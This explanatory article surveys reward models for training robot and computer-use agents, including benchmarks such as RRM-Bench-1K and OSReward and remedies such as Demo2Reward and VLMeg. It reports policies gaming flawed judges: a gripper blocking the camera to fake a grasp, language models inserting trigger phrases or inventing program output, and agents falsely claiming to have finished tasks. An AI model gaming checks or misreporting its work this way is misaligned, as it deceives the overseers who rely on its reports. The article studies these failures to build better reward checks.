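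| Open drawer | 10 | 80 | not tested | Human 90, Gemini Robotics-ER 45 |
| Real robot, one stage | 20 | 55 | 85 | none |
| Real robot, two stages | 20 | 20 | 70 | none |
| Simulated long tasks | 55.6 | 53.4 | 57.4 | Simulator 60.7, Wu and colleagues' progress score 58.9 |

The real-robot figures come from 20 trials each, so 85 and 55 per cent are 17 and 11 successes. The rewards in the first two rows rank in the same order as their accuracy on the test data. In simulation, the RoboReward team found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it.

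Robometer plausibly did better in the middle rows because RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object. The training system used that grade to decide when to end an episode, so it stopped early and rewarded the mistake. But Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared their model with the 4B version of RoboReward, not the 8B version that ranked first in the RoboReward team's test.

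The last row shows much smaller differences. Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward, and success varied by one to three percentage points between evaluation runs. RoboReward may have done poorly in this comparison because they asked it for a reward every ten steps, whereas it was trained to grade finished episodes. Wang and colleagues also found little advantage for a specialized model. In their simulated tasks, Robometer's success output led to 50.6 per cent success, against 49.4 for Qwen3-VL without further training, even though Robometer's training data included those tasks.

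### What a score of 0.8 means

The models above all output numbers, but the numbers answer different questions. In their survey, Liang and colleagues use those questions to sort reward models into five families:

| Question | What 0.8 could mean | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Is it done, or will it fail? | An 80 per cent chance that the robot completed the task | Filtering finished rollouts; with a forecast of failure, stopping a run |
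| How far along is it? | Four-fifths of the task is complete | Dense reward, if the score also falls when the robot loses ground |
| Which is better? | Better than a rollout scoring 0.5, but nothing on its own | Ranking attempts or possible actions |
| What is still to come? | An expected return of 0.8 if the current policy continues | Deciding whether to step in or let the robot recover |
| Several at once | Depends on which output it is | A separate use for each output |

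RoboReward belongs to the first family because it grades how an episode ended. GVL estimates progress, RL-VLM-F learns from comparisons, and Robometer makes several kinds of prediction at once. The fourth family also includes models that estimate the time left or the progress within the current stage.

The difference matters when a program acts on the score. A skilled robot halfway through the lid task could correctly get 0 for completion, 0.5 for progress and 0.9 for expected success. If the program ends the episode at any score above 0.8 and uses the expected-success score, it will stop the robot with the lid still in the air. A designer also can't simply add the scores together. When Wu and colleagues summed a verdict, a progress score and a comparison, their policy reached 55.3 per cent, lower than with any one of the three.

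Some uses also need less accuracy than others. Filtering a data set and choosing the best of several rollouts need only a rough ranking. The model has to detect a failure as it happens to stop a robot in time. A dense reward, which the policy receives throughout the episode, has to be right at every moment.

### A success that the robot undoes

Suppose a robot places a cup on a shelf at step three of five and knocks it over at step five. A verdict on the final frame should be 0. But if a success detector ends the episode at step three, the reward is 1 and the accident never happens in training, so the policy gets no practice in moving the arm away safely.

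A comparison of the last two frames should favour the earlier one. But a high score from a model of expected return can be correct even when the cup is lying on its side, if the robot can easily stand it up again. The score should be much lower if the cup has broken.

With progress scores, the result depends on how the designer turns the score into a reward. Suppose the robot starts at 0 and its correct scores after the five steps are 0.3, 0.6, 1, 1 and 0. A more cautious robot also starts at 0, but it lifts its cup halfway and holds it there, scoring 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

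| Reward at each step | Places the cup, then knocks it over | Holds the cup halfway |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| The change in the score | 0 | 0.5 |

These returns are undiscounted. If the reward is the score itself, the robot that knocks the cup over gets the higher return, because it keeps the rewards from steps three and four. If the reward is the change in the score, the fall cancels the earlier gain, but only if the reward model lowers its score when the cup falls. If the score stayed at 1, this robot would get the same return as a robot that left the cup standing.

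Real reward models often fail to lower their scores when a robot makes a mistake. In one recording from the survey's benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, a robot meant to reshelve books knocked over the shelf. Of nine reward models, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, while two, PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut, ended with higher scores than before. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues show a similar case in which a robot dropped a marker on its way to a pen holder. Robometer's progress score fell sharply, but RoboReward's stayed high.

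Training labels partly explain this. A target of t/T teaches a model that later frames are better, which is true of successful demonstrations but not of accidents. Reversed videos add examples in which progress falls, but a reversed video of a cup being lifted does not look much like a cup toppling over. If a policy trains on a score that misses such events, the reward does not discourage them.

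## False positives and false negatives

A reward model that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways. Besides false positives, it can make *false negatives*, which are successful rollouts that it scores as failures. With r for the true reward and r̂ for the proxy reward, the two error rates are

false positive rate = P(r̂ = 1 | r = 0)  and  false negative rate = P(r̂ = 0 | r = 1).

The false positive rate is the share of failures that earn a reward, and the false negative rate is the share of successes that earn none. With progress scores, the same errors appear as scores that are too high or too low by varying amounts.

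### Why rewarded failures usually do more harm

The argument for worrying more about false positives than false negatives has three premises. First, an untrained policy fails in nearly every rollout, so the reward model has far more failures than successes to misjudge. Second, training reinforces the failures that earn a reward, so they recur. Third, a false negative only withholds a reward. The policy can succeed again, and the reward model may score that success correctly, so false negatives slow learning without changing its direction.

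Figures from Gumbsch and colleagues show how much the first premise matters. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot puts a can into a container. With a generic instruction, their VLM passed every successful clip and 26.1 per cent of the unsuccessful ones. With an instruction found by automatic search, it passed 68.8 per cent of the successful clips and none of the others. Suppose a policy succeeds in 2 per cent of 1,000 rollouts:

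| | Generic instruction | Optimized instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded successes, out of 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Rewarded failures, out of 980 | 256 | 0 |
| Share of rewards that go to real successes | 7% | 100% |

Gumbsch and colleagues measured these rates on clips of three demonstrations, not on policy rollouts. An expert's unfinished attempt may look quite different from a clumsy policy's failure, so the 7 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate for a real training run.

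The third premise needs a small correction, because GRPO can penalize a success that the VLM misses. If the VLM recognizes only one of two successes in a group of eight, the other gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as a failure, and the update makes it slightly less probable. Over many groups, successes still become more probable as long as they earn rewards more often than failures do.

### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

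The second premise holds only if the policy can reproduce whatever caused the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if, given the true result, it doesn't depend on the task or on what the model did, and *systematic* if it does. For example, a detector that passes one failure in ten by chance makes random errors. If it instead passes every rollout in which the gripper holds the can above the container, its errors are systematic, and a policy can learn to stop at that point.

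For random errors, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast GRPO reduces the policy's failure rate p:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the step size, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is 1 minus both error rates. J is also the share of successes that earn a reward minus the share of failures that do. If J is positive, failures become rarer. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. Rad and colleagues flipped rewards at random while training a language model to write Python, and the change from learning to unlearning came at J = 0, as predicted.

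On the can task J is 0.739 with the generic instruction and 0.688 with the optimized one, so the generic instruction looks slightly better. But false positives also raise σ when real successes are rare. Putting the measured rates into the formula gives these speeds, as a percentage of the speed with a perfect detector:

| Policy's success rate | Generic instruction | Optimized instruction |
|---|---|---|
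| 2% | 23 | 83 |
| 50% | 77 | 72 |
| 95% | 85 | 32 |

Early in training, even purely random false positives do great harm, more than false negatives do. False negatives become the larger problem late in training, when nearly every rollout succeeds and the missed successes add most of the noise. The formula behind this pattern assumes large groups and small updates, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

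Experiments confirm that policies can tolerate a good deal of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model on short programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Reversing up to 20 per cent of groups lowered the average score by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30 per cent lowered it by about 2, though larger losses are within the uncertainty. A reversed group pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, so reversing 20 per cent of groups leaves 60 per cent of the signal on average. Errors in single attempts did more damage, and reversing 10 per cent of attempts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but warn that those runs don't show that avoiding false positives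 is generally more important.

Models differ in how much reward error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect reward checks for language models. In one of these studies, a Qwen model still learned well with the reward reversed on 40 per cent of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30 per cent. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty limits how far the policy can change.

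Systematic false positives are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues trained small language models on sums with decimals and planted errors in the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that the resulting accuracy was 85.6 per cent with a correct checker, 64.3 per cent when the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6 per cent when it instead accepted any containing "python". In the "Certainly" case, the model put the word in front of ordinary, mostly correct working, but in the "python" case it learned to write something like a program and then invent its output.

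To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average true advantage of the outputs that contained each trigger. If those outputs were better than average, accuracy tended to plateau, because the model soon earned the full reward whether or not its answer was right. If they were worse than average and common from the start, training usually destroyed the skill. If they were worse than average but rare, the trigger tended to disappear.

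A checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well training went. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, while another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at first, but training with it went worse, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false negatives did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. To counter false positives, Egashira and colleagues switched to a correct checker at regular intervals. Using it every tenth step was enough to make a plateau temporary, but preventing collapse required using it every second step, and in most cases the model still produced the trigger.

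Such errors can occur without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with a stock opening. After training against it, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs had become the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, however, incomplete tests for short programs inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, because the policy did not learn to exploit the gaps. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Still, a robot policy that can recreate the frames that misled a frozen VLM can usually recreate the error too.

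### Searching for a stricter instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues showed the failure in a simulated task where a robot arm picks up a nut and places it on a peg. They queried the VLM at every step and trained the policy on its outputs. In five runs the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. The VLM often classified the attempt as a success when the robot had only picked up the nut.

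The detector's false positive rate on the demonstration clips was only 5.3 per cent, but it recognized just 0.6 per cent of the successes. J was therefore about −0.05, meaning that a failure was more likely to earn a reward than a success. Gumbsch and colleagues set up this run as an illustration. Querying a VLM at every step would be too slow on a real robot, and in their other experiments they queried the VLM once, at the end of each episode.

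Their remedy, Demo2Reward, searches for a better instruction before the policy starts training:

1. The program cuts each demonstration of T steps into T clips. All start at the first step, and each has a label for whether the task is complete at its end.
2. A second VLM, the meta-critic, receives a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the first VLM misjudged. It writes a new instruction.
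3. The first VLM judges the clips with the new instruction, and the program keeps the instruction if the result improves.
4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times.

The program measures improvement with

O = TNR + 0.01 · TPR,

where TNR is the share of failures that the VLM rejects and TPR is the share of successes that it recognizes. This weights failures 100 to 1. A perfect instruction scores 1.01, and one that makes the VLM reject everything scores 1.00. An instruction that recognizes every success but lets 2 per cent of failures through scores only 0.99. The search can therefore settle on a useless instruction that never gives a reward, and it rarely escapes from one. Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches per task, using two different meta-critics, and kept the best result.

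Measured on the demonstration clips, the search changed the verdicts as follows:

| Task | Successes recognized, before → after | Failures rewarded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Nut onto peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

In the last row, the optimized instruction missed 93 per cent of the successful clips, yet the policy trained with it did better than the one trained with the generic instruction. At a success rate of 2 per cent, only about a third of the rewards from the generic instruction would have gone to real successes.

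In four other simulated tasks, with ten runs each, the optimized instructions raised success by up to 40 per cent. In the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. When a real robot was trained to put a lid on a pot, the optimized instruction worked as well as the gripper-position test. After about 100 episodes, the robot's success rate was 20 per cent higher than with the generic instruction, averaged over three runs.

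Demo2Reward handles only yes-or-no rewards and needs an initial instruction to improve on. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that it could overfit to a few demonstrations if the visual conditions change later. Some of the instructions are concerning even without such a change. One instruction for closing a box doesn't require the lid to be closed. It accepts a final frame in which the gripper has lifted the box and a green dot is visible on top. Policies trained with alternative instructions like this one reached similar success rates, so the loophole caused no visible harm in these runs, but three demonstrations can't rule out that another policy would exploit it.

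### Noise in similarity scores

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied false positives in rewards based on the similarity between images and text. The agents played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, a grid world with a sequence of goals. The similarity models gave high scores even when the researchers played a video backwards, added "do not" to the instruction, or swapped the order of two tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

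In Crafter, about 98 per cent of the video and instruction pairs that the main reward models accepted in testing were correct matches. But the test pairs came from expert play, and agents trained on the models' rewards did worse than agents trained without them.

Huang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by building artificial reward models from the game's internal data. One removed a share of the correct rewards (false negatives), and the other added rewards a tenth as large to the same share of irrelevant states (false positives). The false positives did more harm. The researchers also give a theoretical argument, which treats the extra reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. If the estimate is never too high, the loss it can cause has an upper bound, and a false positive removes that bound. This shows only that a large loss is possible, so the experiment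 is stronger evidence.

Their proposed reward, BiMI, replaces the continuous similarity score with

r = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p(l), 0).

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity reaches a threshold q, which Huang and colleagues set so that at least 90 per cent of correct pairs should pass. The agent can collect this reward only once per instruction. The reward is reduced by p(l), instruction l's share of all threshold crossings under the previous policy, so instructions that seem to succeed all the time give a smaller reward. For example, if "climb the ladder" made up 40 per cent of the crossings, the reward for it would be 0.6.

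The table shows scores for a version that judges single frames. The novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and uses no VLM.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

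BiMI scored three times as high as plain similarity in Minigrid, but its results were weaker when compared with using no VLM. Combining it with a novelty bonus clearly beat the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge, and in Crafter every version with a VLM did worse than the game's own reward. BiMI's discount penalizes repeated actions, but Crafter requires some, such as drinking. With the threshold and no discount, the score there was 10.7.

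### When missed successes stop learning

Missed successes can prevent learning, rather than just slow it, if the policy rarely succeeds or the detector rarely recognizes success. Suppose a policy succeeds on average once in 1,000 rollouts and is trained for 1,000. Even with a perfect detector, there is a 37 per cent chance that the policy never succeeds and so gets no reward. The chance of no reward rises to 50 per cent if the detector recognizes 68.8 per cent of successes, and to 94 per cent if it recognizes 6.7 per cent. In the last case, the reward would teach the policy almost nothing, even with no false positives.

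Huang and colleagues' own results support this objection. They tested further artificial rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, with five runs each:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Game only | 0% |
| Correct rewards for following instructions | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 100% |
| Novelty bonus, plus instruction rewards that also pay near the target | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus, plus instruction rewards that ignore the order of steps | 16.7% |

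The paper counts the novelty bonus alone as a case in which the reward model misses every success, and concludes that false positives are worse than false negatives. But the agent also received no instruction rewards in the first row, where it always failed. Missing every success was harmless only because the novelty bonus alone led the agent to the goal.

The objection therefore holds when the policy is likely to produce hardly any recognized successes within its budget and has no other guidance, or when the detector rejects every kind of success the policy can produce. The generic instruction for pulling a box with a stick had no false positives on the clips, but it recognized no successes either. False negatives can also be most common where they do the most harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6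 per cent of those to the easiest quarter.

Demo2Reward avoids much of this danger because it uses demonstrations to train its policies. One of its two training algorithms draws half of every batch from demonstrations, and the other starts with a policy that imitates them. A detector that misses 93 per cent of successes might be good enough for these policies but useless for one trained without demonstrations.

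### A success check with a gate

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, trained robot policies from scratch with a system called VLMeg. They argue that VLMs are better at recognizing success than at producing exact scores, so VLMeg asks a frozen VLM, GPT-5.5, for one verdict on selected episodes:

1. A video generator, adapted with three to five expert videos, receives the first camera image and produces a video of the robot completing the task.
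2. During the rollout, a small network compares each camera image with the last part of that video. If no image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the success reward is 0 and the VLM is not called.
3. Otherwise the program picks the most similar image. The VLM compares it with the first image of the episode and the last image of the generated video, and answers 1 or 0.
4. Every step of the episode receives ten times this verdict, plus a dense exploration reward for following the generated video.

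The reference images and the gate are meant to keep the VLM from judging cases where it is inaccurate. In a small test with 20 images of a robot turning a tap, its accuracy was 42 per cent without reference images and 100 per cent with them. When the arm's position differed clearly from the expert's, the VLM passed 2 of 10 successes and 2 of 10 failures, so J was zero.

VLMeg outperformed five trained reward models, including RoboReward and Robometer, in all 12 simulated tasks. It also beat RoboReward in three tasks on a real robot arm, where people could step in to help. VLMeg also had the exploration reward and a much stronger VLM, so the comparison doesn't show that verdicts are better than dense scores in general. VLMeg did substantially worse when an open model with 8 billion parameters replaced GPT-5.5.

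Removing parts of the system gives clearer evidence. Without the VLM, the policy could earn high rewards by copying the expert's arm movements without moving the object. Without the exploration reward, the verdicts were too rare for efficient learning, which is consistent with the objection. Without the gate, the VLM judged the final image of every episode and made more mistakes. But the gate can also cause false negatives. If the robot completes the task in a way that looks unlike the generated video, the episode never reaches the VLM and the robot receives only the exploration reward.

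## Judging from incomplete evidence

A reward model scores a record of a rollout, such as camera images or an agent's log. Two rollouts can leave identical records when only one completed the task, and no reward model can distinguish them. In other cases, the record shows whether the task was completed, but that detail has too little influence on the score. Either way, a policy can earn reward by making the record look successful without completing the task.

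### A gripper in front of the camera

In 2017, a simulated robot trained with the method of Christiano and colleagues was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The human judges compared short clips that showed the scene from a single angle. The developers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

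A camera cannot record depth directly. In the standard pinhole model, a point at (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance in front of the camera, appears in the image at

(fX / Z, fY / Z),

where f is the focal length. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number changes nothing, so all points on a line through the camera land on the same spot. Suppose the target is 1 metre away and the gripper stops 10 centimetres short of it on that line. The two overlap in the image, and the remaining clues are that the gripper covers the target and looks about 11 per cent larger than it should.

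In 2025, three students at Stanford University looked for the same problem with a VLM as the judge. A simulated arm had to bring its gripper to a red target, and the open VLM Gemma-3 scored the camera images. Before training, the students checked how well the scores followed the true distance. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and target were equally far from the camera, but −0.2 when one was behind the other. They then trained a policy on the scores and tested it on 100 random targets. The gripper ended up in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight in more than 80 per cent of attempts, and reached the target in only 7 per cent.

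To fix this, the students varied the camera angle. They described the angles as random, but half of the parallel simulations used a front view and half a side view. A depth error in the front view appears as a sideways error in the side view, so the policy could no longer exploit it in every simulation. The clustering disappeared and success rose to 41 per cent.

The source is a course report on one simulated task. Each training run took about 35 hours, so the students could do only a few. The report gives the original success rate as 7 per cent in one place and 0 in another, and even with the remedy most attempts missed the target. The remedy also works only on errors that change with the viewpoint. It would not help if the VLM confused two objects from every angle, or if what it needed to see were inside a closed drawer.

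### Four contrasts on real robots

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published a benchmark for such cases, RRM-Bench-1K, together with their survey of robotic reward models. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, filmed by up to three cameras. The robots were running learned policies, so the failures are natural. Annotators marked the moments when the robot completed part of a task, failed at it or undid it. A program turned these marks into a task-state score, which falls when the robot loses progress.

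The team tested 27 evaluators, including reward models from all five families in the survey and general VLMs such as GPT-6.1 Sol. In the main test, the evaluators judged whether the task state rose or fell in each of 17,381 one-second steps where it changed. It fell in only 1,702 of them. The general VLMs either compared two successive images or scored a whole sequence at once.

The benchmark groups its difficult videos into four contrasts. In the first, the robot makes the right motion but doesn't achieve the intended effect. In one such video, the robot made a watering motion but did not water the plant, and the can later tipped over. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators, six of which kept or raised their scores after the failed watering.

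In the second contrast, the robot breaks a condition of the task, typically by putting an object in the wrong place, though the grasp, transport and release can all look perfect. Wrong placements caused 54 of the falls. The general VLMs detected between 4 and 35 per cent of these when comparing pairs of images, and at most 6 per cent when scoring sequences. That was hardly more often than they reported falls overall. They did clearly better on the 704 falls that followed a dropped object or a failed release, since a drop looks like a setback. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. Some specialized models, including Robometer, responded to wrong placements more often, but none detected more than half.

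To see how often complete failures still earn a high final score, the team took 34 failed attempts from these two groups. It counted how many scored at least as high as a typical completed attempt at the same task:

| Evaluator | Failed attempts with a success-level score |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| TOPReward | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

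With so few attempts, a single video accounts for 3 per cent, so the order at the top means little. But the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be chance.

The third contrast is about progress that the robot makes and then loses, as when it knocks over something it has put in place. Robometer detected 55 per cent of these losses and a version of Robo-Dopamine 68 per cent, while RoboReward detected none. VLAC-Cut detected 15 per cent, although it was the best specialized model at detecting losses of progress in general from a single camera. These figures come from 66 losses in only seven attempts, so they could change considerably with more data.

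The fourth contrast compares 347 videos in which the camera misses the decisive part of the scene with better views of the same attempts. The accuracy measure is Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. An F1 score combines the share of reported changes that are real with the share of real changes that the evaluator reports. A program that always answered "rising" would get 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, or 0.474 on average. The poorer view lowered the scores of 24 of 26 evaluators, by up to 0.129. RynnValue-8B, for example, dropped from 0.570 to 0.441.

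A missing view can also hide a success. In one video, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera, but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer. If the 0.04 were used as the reward, it would be a false negative.

### No way to answer "cannot tell"

Twenty-two of the videos show nothing relevant to the task. When comparing pairs of images from these videos, six of the seven general VLMs still reported progress in 55 to 99 per cent of the steps. Liang and colleagues conclude that no evaluator indicates when the view needed to judge progress is missing.

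However, the test gave the evaluators no way to signal that evidence was missing. The prompt for pairs required an answer of +1 or −1, and the specialized models always output a score. When the general VLMs scored whole sequences of the same videos, their scores stayed almost constant. That is a sensible response to seeing nothing, but the test counted it as an error because the task was progressing out of view. The finding is therefore strong evidence about how developers currently query reward models, but weaker evidence about whether a VLM could recognize missing information if "cannot tell" were an allowed answer. Given that answer, a training program could exclude the rollout from the update instead of treating a guess as a reward.

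Adding cameras is a more direct remedy. With three synchronized views in one query, GPT-6.1 Sol's Macro-F1 for pairs rose from 0.635 to 0.727. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine also improved, and they did better with three cameras and a poor main view than with one good view. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into a single picture, did not improve. Changing which camera came first also altered some of the answers.

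### Scores that follow the clock

Time and progress usually rise together, so Liang and colleagues separated them by examining 131 attempts in which the robot lost progress or never finished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores in most of these attempts correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state. The share was 75 per cent for Robometer and 39 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. The two correlations typically differed by at most 0.05, so this is a general tendency and not a sign that the scores ignore the task.

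RoboReward shows how a common test can hide the problem. On successful videos, its scores had a 0.81 correlation with time, one of the highest among the specialized models. But its F1 score for falls was 0.07, the lowest of them all. Its score stayed the same in 73 per cent of the steps where the task state changed, partly because a five-grade scale is too coarse for second-by-second changes. Its developers trained it to grade finished episodes, and it does that well. Of the attempts in the top tenth by final RoboReward score, 93 per cent were fully complete, compared with 47 per cent of a random selection. The figure for Robometer's top tenth was 100 per cent.

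As a dense reward, a score that rises with time whatever the robot does would let the policy gain by prolonging a plausible-looking attempt.

### Agents that operate computers

An agent that operates a computer also leaves an incomplete record. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of such a task as including files, databases, application memory and network connections, many of which never appear on the screen. If the training system cannot inspect them, the reward has to be based on what it can observe. A screenshot may show that the agent saved a spreadsheet but not whether it contains the right numbers.

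The record often also includes the agent's own reasoning and its description of each action. A computer-use agent can change this part of the record just by writing that it has finished, whereas a robot has to move something to change a camera image.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well VLMs judge such records. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, of which about 800 passed a check by other annotators. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then carried out the approved instructions on live websites, Windows, Ubuntu and an emulated Android phone. An automatic filter removed runs spoiled by technical faults, which left 1,128 runs.

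Three annotators independently reviewed every screenshot and all of the agent's text from each run, then recorded their judgments and reasons. All three agreed on 75 per cent of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed the rest and reached a joint verdict. The reviewers also discarded 109 runs of poor quality, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures. A run counted as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it in the environment. The labelling took about 800 hours.

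The 27 VLM judges received the instruction, the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions. The table shows some of these judges, along with two that Sun and colleagues trained, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, and Qwen3.5-9B, the open model they built OS-Shepherd-9B from. The hard subset contains 284 of the runs.

| Judge | Failures accepted, all runs | Failures accepted, hard subset | Successes recognized, all runs | Successes recognized, hard subset |
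|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 30.3% | 91.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 32.3% | 91.8% | 66.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 20.8% | 57.9% | 95.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 91.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.1% | 85.9% | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% | 42.4% | 86.6% | 66.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8% | 39.9% | 85.0% | 68.6% |

Most judges were too lenient. Across all of them, accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes by three to one. The most common error was accepting a run that had stopped short of the goal, usually after the agent claimed to have finished. This error made up two-thirds of all mistakes and at least 48 per cent of each judge's mistakes. Stronger models have appeared since, but Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepted 40 per cent of the failures, supplied the reward in the lid task. Judging computer-use records is different from judging five pictures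 of a pot, so that rate can't be applied to the lid task, but it shows how lenient a popular judge can be.

Even the best judge would give a weak agent noisy rewards. If the agent succeeds in 10 per cent of its runs and the judges' error rates stay the same, only about 48 per cent of the rewards from Claude Opus 4.8 would go to real successes, and about 22 per cent of those from Qwen3.5-9B.

### The agent's text and the screen

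To find out what the verdicts depend on, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the record at a time:

| Change to the record | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different selection of screenshots | less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Agent's thoughts removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Thoughts and actions both removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

Choosing different screenshots changed the judge's verdicts no more often than rerunning the same judge with some randomness, which changes 6 to 9 per cent of them. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen made no consistent difference either. The text had a much larger effect.

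Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges' reliance on the agent's account, which leads them to accept false claims of success. In one of their examples, the task required the terminal command "git status". The agent's account suggested that it had succeeded, but the command never appeared on the screen. On the hard subset, judges also missed more failures caused by misreading the screen or clicking in the wrong place than failures of planning, which are easier to recognize from the text.

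The experiment does not fully prove this explanation. Removing the text made the judges less accurate, so on balance the text was useful evidence. Most of the lost accuracy came from removing the agent's actions, but its claims of success are in its commentary. A more direct test would be to delete or reverse only the closing claim and count how many verdicts change. The judges were lenient even though their prompt included a warning that the history might wrongly claim success, so the leniency is not easy to remove by instruction.

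### The hard subset

Human annotators had initially disagreed on most of the runs in the hard subset. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, corrected 18 labels and kept 284 runs, of which 70 per cent are failures. Every judge's accuracy dropped on this subset, by 20 to 43 percentage points. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled 69.7 per cent of the runs correctly, which is also what a program would score by calling every run a failure. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also correctly labelled about 70 per cent of the successes, all of which such a program would miss.

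Sun and colleagues selected these runs for their difficulty, so the error rates are not representative of ordinary use. But training also favours failures that a judge accepts, and the hard subset is full of such failures.

### Training a stricter judge

The most reliable judges were expensive. A modest training run with 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues therefore trained their own judges, called OS-Shepherd, from two open Qwen3.5 models:

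1. Several strong VLMs judged a large collection of other runs. The team kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented.
2. The Qwen models learned to reproduce the verdicts and the reasoning behind them from 96,600 examples.
3. The team collected about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes, that the new judge got wrong by default but right in some repeated attempts. It then trained the judge on them with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format.

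For the smaller model, this cut the share of failures accepted from 40.1 to 14.0 per cent, but raised the share of successes missed from 1.1 to 13.4 per cent. J, which is 1 minus both error rates, rose from 0.59 to 0.73 overall and from 0.12 to 0.24 on the hard subset. The larger model did only slightly better on the hard subset and no better overall. The 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68 with the smaller model.

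The labels may be a weakness, because strong judges tend to make the same mistakes, and runs that they all misjudge can enter the training data with the wrong label. The improvement still carried over to three older benchmarks that check success with hand-written programs, and the OS-Shepherd models were the best open judges on two of them. All these tests measure verdicts on finished runs. Sun and colleagues did not report training a computer-use agent on OS-Shepherd's rewards, so it is unknown how accurate the judge would remain if a policy learned to exploit the judge's errors.

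### Changing the evidence

A stricter judge still works from the same record. Other remedies change the way a system uses the record, or what is in it.

ZeroGUI, a training system for computer-use agents, rewards a run only if every answer is "success". This unanimous vote adds no evidence and, like the five-answer vote that Wang and colleagues used, catches only errors on which the answers vary. It also rejects more real successes. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that voting helps only a little, because repeated answers from one judge rarely differ and different judges tend to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge was right on 99 per cent of the runs, but a vote can't show which one.

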